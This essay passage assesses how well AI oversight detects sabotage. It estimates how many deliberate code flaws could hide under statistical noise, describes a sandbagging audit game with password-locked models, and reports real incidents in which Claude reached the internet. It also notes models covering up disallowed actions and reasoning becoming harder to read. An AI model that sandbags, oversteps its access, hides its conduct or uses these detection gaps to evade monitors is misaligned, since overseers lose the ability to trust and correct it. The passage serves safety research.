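Estimating a language model's baseline to within 10% would be a good result. Deployment Simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if an investigator used a forecast of 10,000 flaws as the baseline, an actual count of 15,000 would look like an ordinary forecasting error.

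### Narrowing the hiding place

Running a trusted model on the same million tasks at the same time can provide a better baseline. Luck then affects both counts, so the untrusted model can hide √2 times as many flaws, or about 420. But this works only if the two models would have the same flaw rate if both were honest. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes than an older trusted one, and nobody knows exactly how many fewer. If their honest rates could differ by a tenth, the untrusted model can again hide about 1,000 flaws.

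Reducing innocent errors helps more. If better testing cut the accidental flaw rate from 1% to 0.01%, a million programs would contain about 100 accidental flaws. Random variation could then mask only about 30 deliberate flaws, and a 10% uncertainty in the baseline could mask only 10. People could also investigate every flawed program. If 300 deliberate flaws survived the testing, they would make up 75% of all remaining flaws, compared with 3% at the old accidental flaw rate. The testing would probably remove some of the deliberate flaws too.

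An investigator can also measure outcomes instead of counting flaws. The outcome could be whether the trained system became safer, for a model that does safety research, or how many attacks succeed against the finished software, for a coding assistant. Sabotage that changes the outcome by less than the measurement error may go undetected, but its damage to that outcome is also smaller than that error. This works well against sabotage whose harm accumulates, such as slightly poor work on thousands of experiments. It doesn't help with a single backdoor that nobody has used yet, because the damage comes after the measurement.

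Investigators get some protection against a model that adapts to known checks if they decide what to count after the model has finished its work. The model might avoid behaviours it expects them to look for, but it can't revise old outputs when someone thinks of a new question. However, if the model behaved well throughout because it suspected some kind of test, investigators will find nothing with a new question either. Højmark and colleagues' work on reward-seeking suggests that a general guess about what a grader wants can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

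### An audit of models trained to underperform

Sandbagging means hiding an ability by performing badly on purpose. If a model did this on a test of dangerous skills, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest that tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

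One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they did worse than they could on at least one test unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password let the team prove that a model could do better. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password, and the difference had to be significant in McNemar's test on 100 questions. The other three models were harmless and had to stay within 5 points of the original model's scores, but the team could give them odd habits that might attract suspicion.

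A second team of the same size, the auditors, had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and compare the models with a weaker model they knew was harmless. They could also use probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. To win, they had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50%, with evidence that a referee found convincing.

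They caught only one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, so they classified one of the five correctly. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed. They still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model.

Transcript analysis failed because the sandbagging models had learned to underperform convincingly, and the harmless models had odd habits that looked like sandbagging. It worked better in an earlier practice round, where the first team made only a token effort to fool the auditors, though the auditors still missed one sandbagging model.

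The game also shows how much detection depends on the baseline. Anyone with the password could prove sandbagging with 100 questions by comparing the model's scores with and without it. The auditors had only the lower scores, so they couldn't directly measure how well each model would do if it tried, and they couldn't infer this from a weaker model's scores.

Fine-tuning partly solves this. Training on a single correct example from the test restored every sandbagging model's full performance. Fine-tuning was also the auditors' best method of detection, but harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use fine-tuning to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. Examples from other tests did not have the same effect, so developers need at least one correct answer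 to the kind of question being tested.

Five models and one team of auditors are far too few to estimate how often such audits fail. Even if the five were a random sample, one correct answer in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. The results are also hard to apply to ordinary models, because the training resembles what a malicious developer might do and left the models with no need to reason about their strategy where an auditor could read it. A model that developed sandbagging by accident might be easier to catch because its reasoning revealed the sandbagging, or harder because it actively resisted attempts to elicit its abilities. The success of fine-tuning may not carry over to a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

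### Searching for conduct that nobody trained

The four cybersecurity incidents are a different kind of evidence, because nobody had trained the models to misbehave for a demonstration. They also show how investigators can miss misbehaviour that leaves clear traces. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August 2026, while preparing material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident.

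Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Recovering all four is a useful check, but four cases can't establish that the search is highly sensitive. If it caught each such incident with probability s, it would catch all four with probability s⁴. Setting this to 5% gives

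s = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 47%

so a search that misses about half of such incidents could still have passed the check. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones. And a break-in over the internet leaves an address for software to find, whereas deliberately mediocre research leaves no comparable sign.

Graders often look for signs of intent in a model's visible reasoning. Williams and colleagues say that this generally works today, but warn that later models may skip steps in their reasoning, write it less clearly or learn to obscure their intent. GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning is one sign that visible reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports another sign, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Graders therefore see less of how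 these models reason, though this doesn't mean that the models are hiding anything.

Because of these concerns, Lindsey says, Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Some of the tools translate that activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them in production. Such a monitor might reveal why a model made a mistake when the mistake looks ordinary. It could also help after an incident, since investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. According to Lindsey, Claude and other systems have already tried to cover up disallowed actions, so concealment isn't confined to models that researchers trained to deceive.

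The audit game offers some support for examining a model's internals. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many of the tests, and did better overall than reading transcripts. But they also raised false alarms on harmless models, and the auditors found the results hard to interpret or trust. Lindsey's team doesn't consider its own tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Customers and regulators who see only outputs can't use such tools without the developer's cooperation.

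### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the remaining risk is low despite these gaps. It separates misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that a severe, unknown problem of the pervasive kind is very unlikely. For context-dependent problems, which tests are more likely to miss, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. The limitations it lists include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

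METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. But they based this view mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

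METR's reason for agreeing matters because limited ability is a temporary protection. If the next model is more capable and the same methods again find nothing, the result will be less reassuring, because the methods' statistical power, meaning their chance of detecting a problem that exists, is unknown.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't examine the models or transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.
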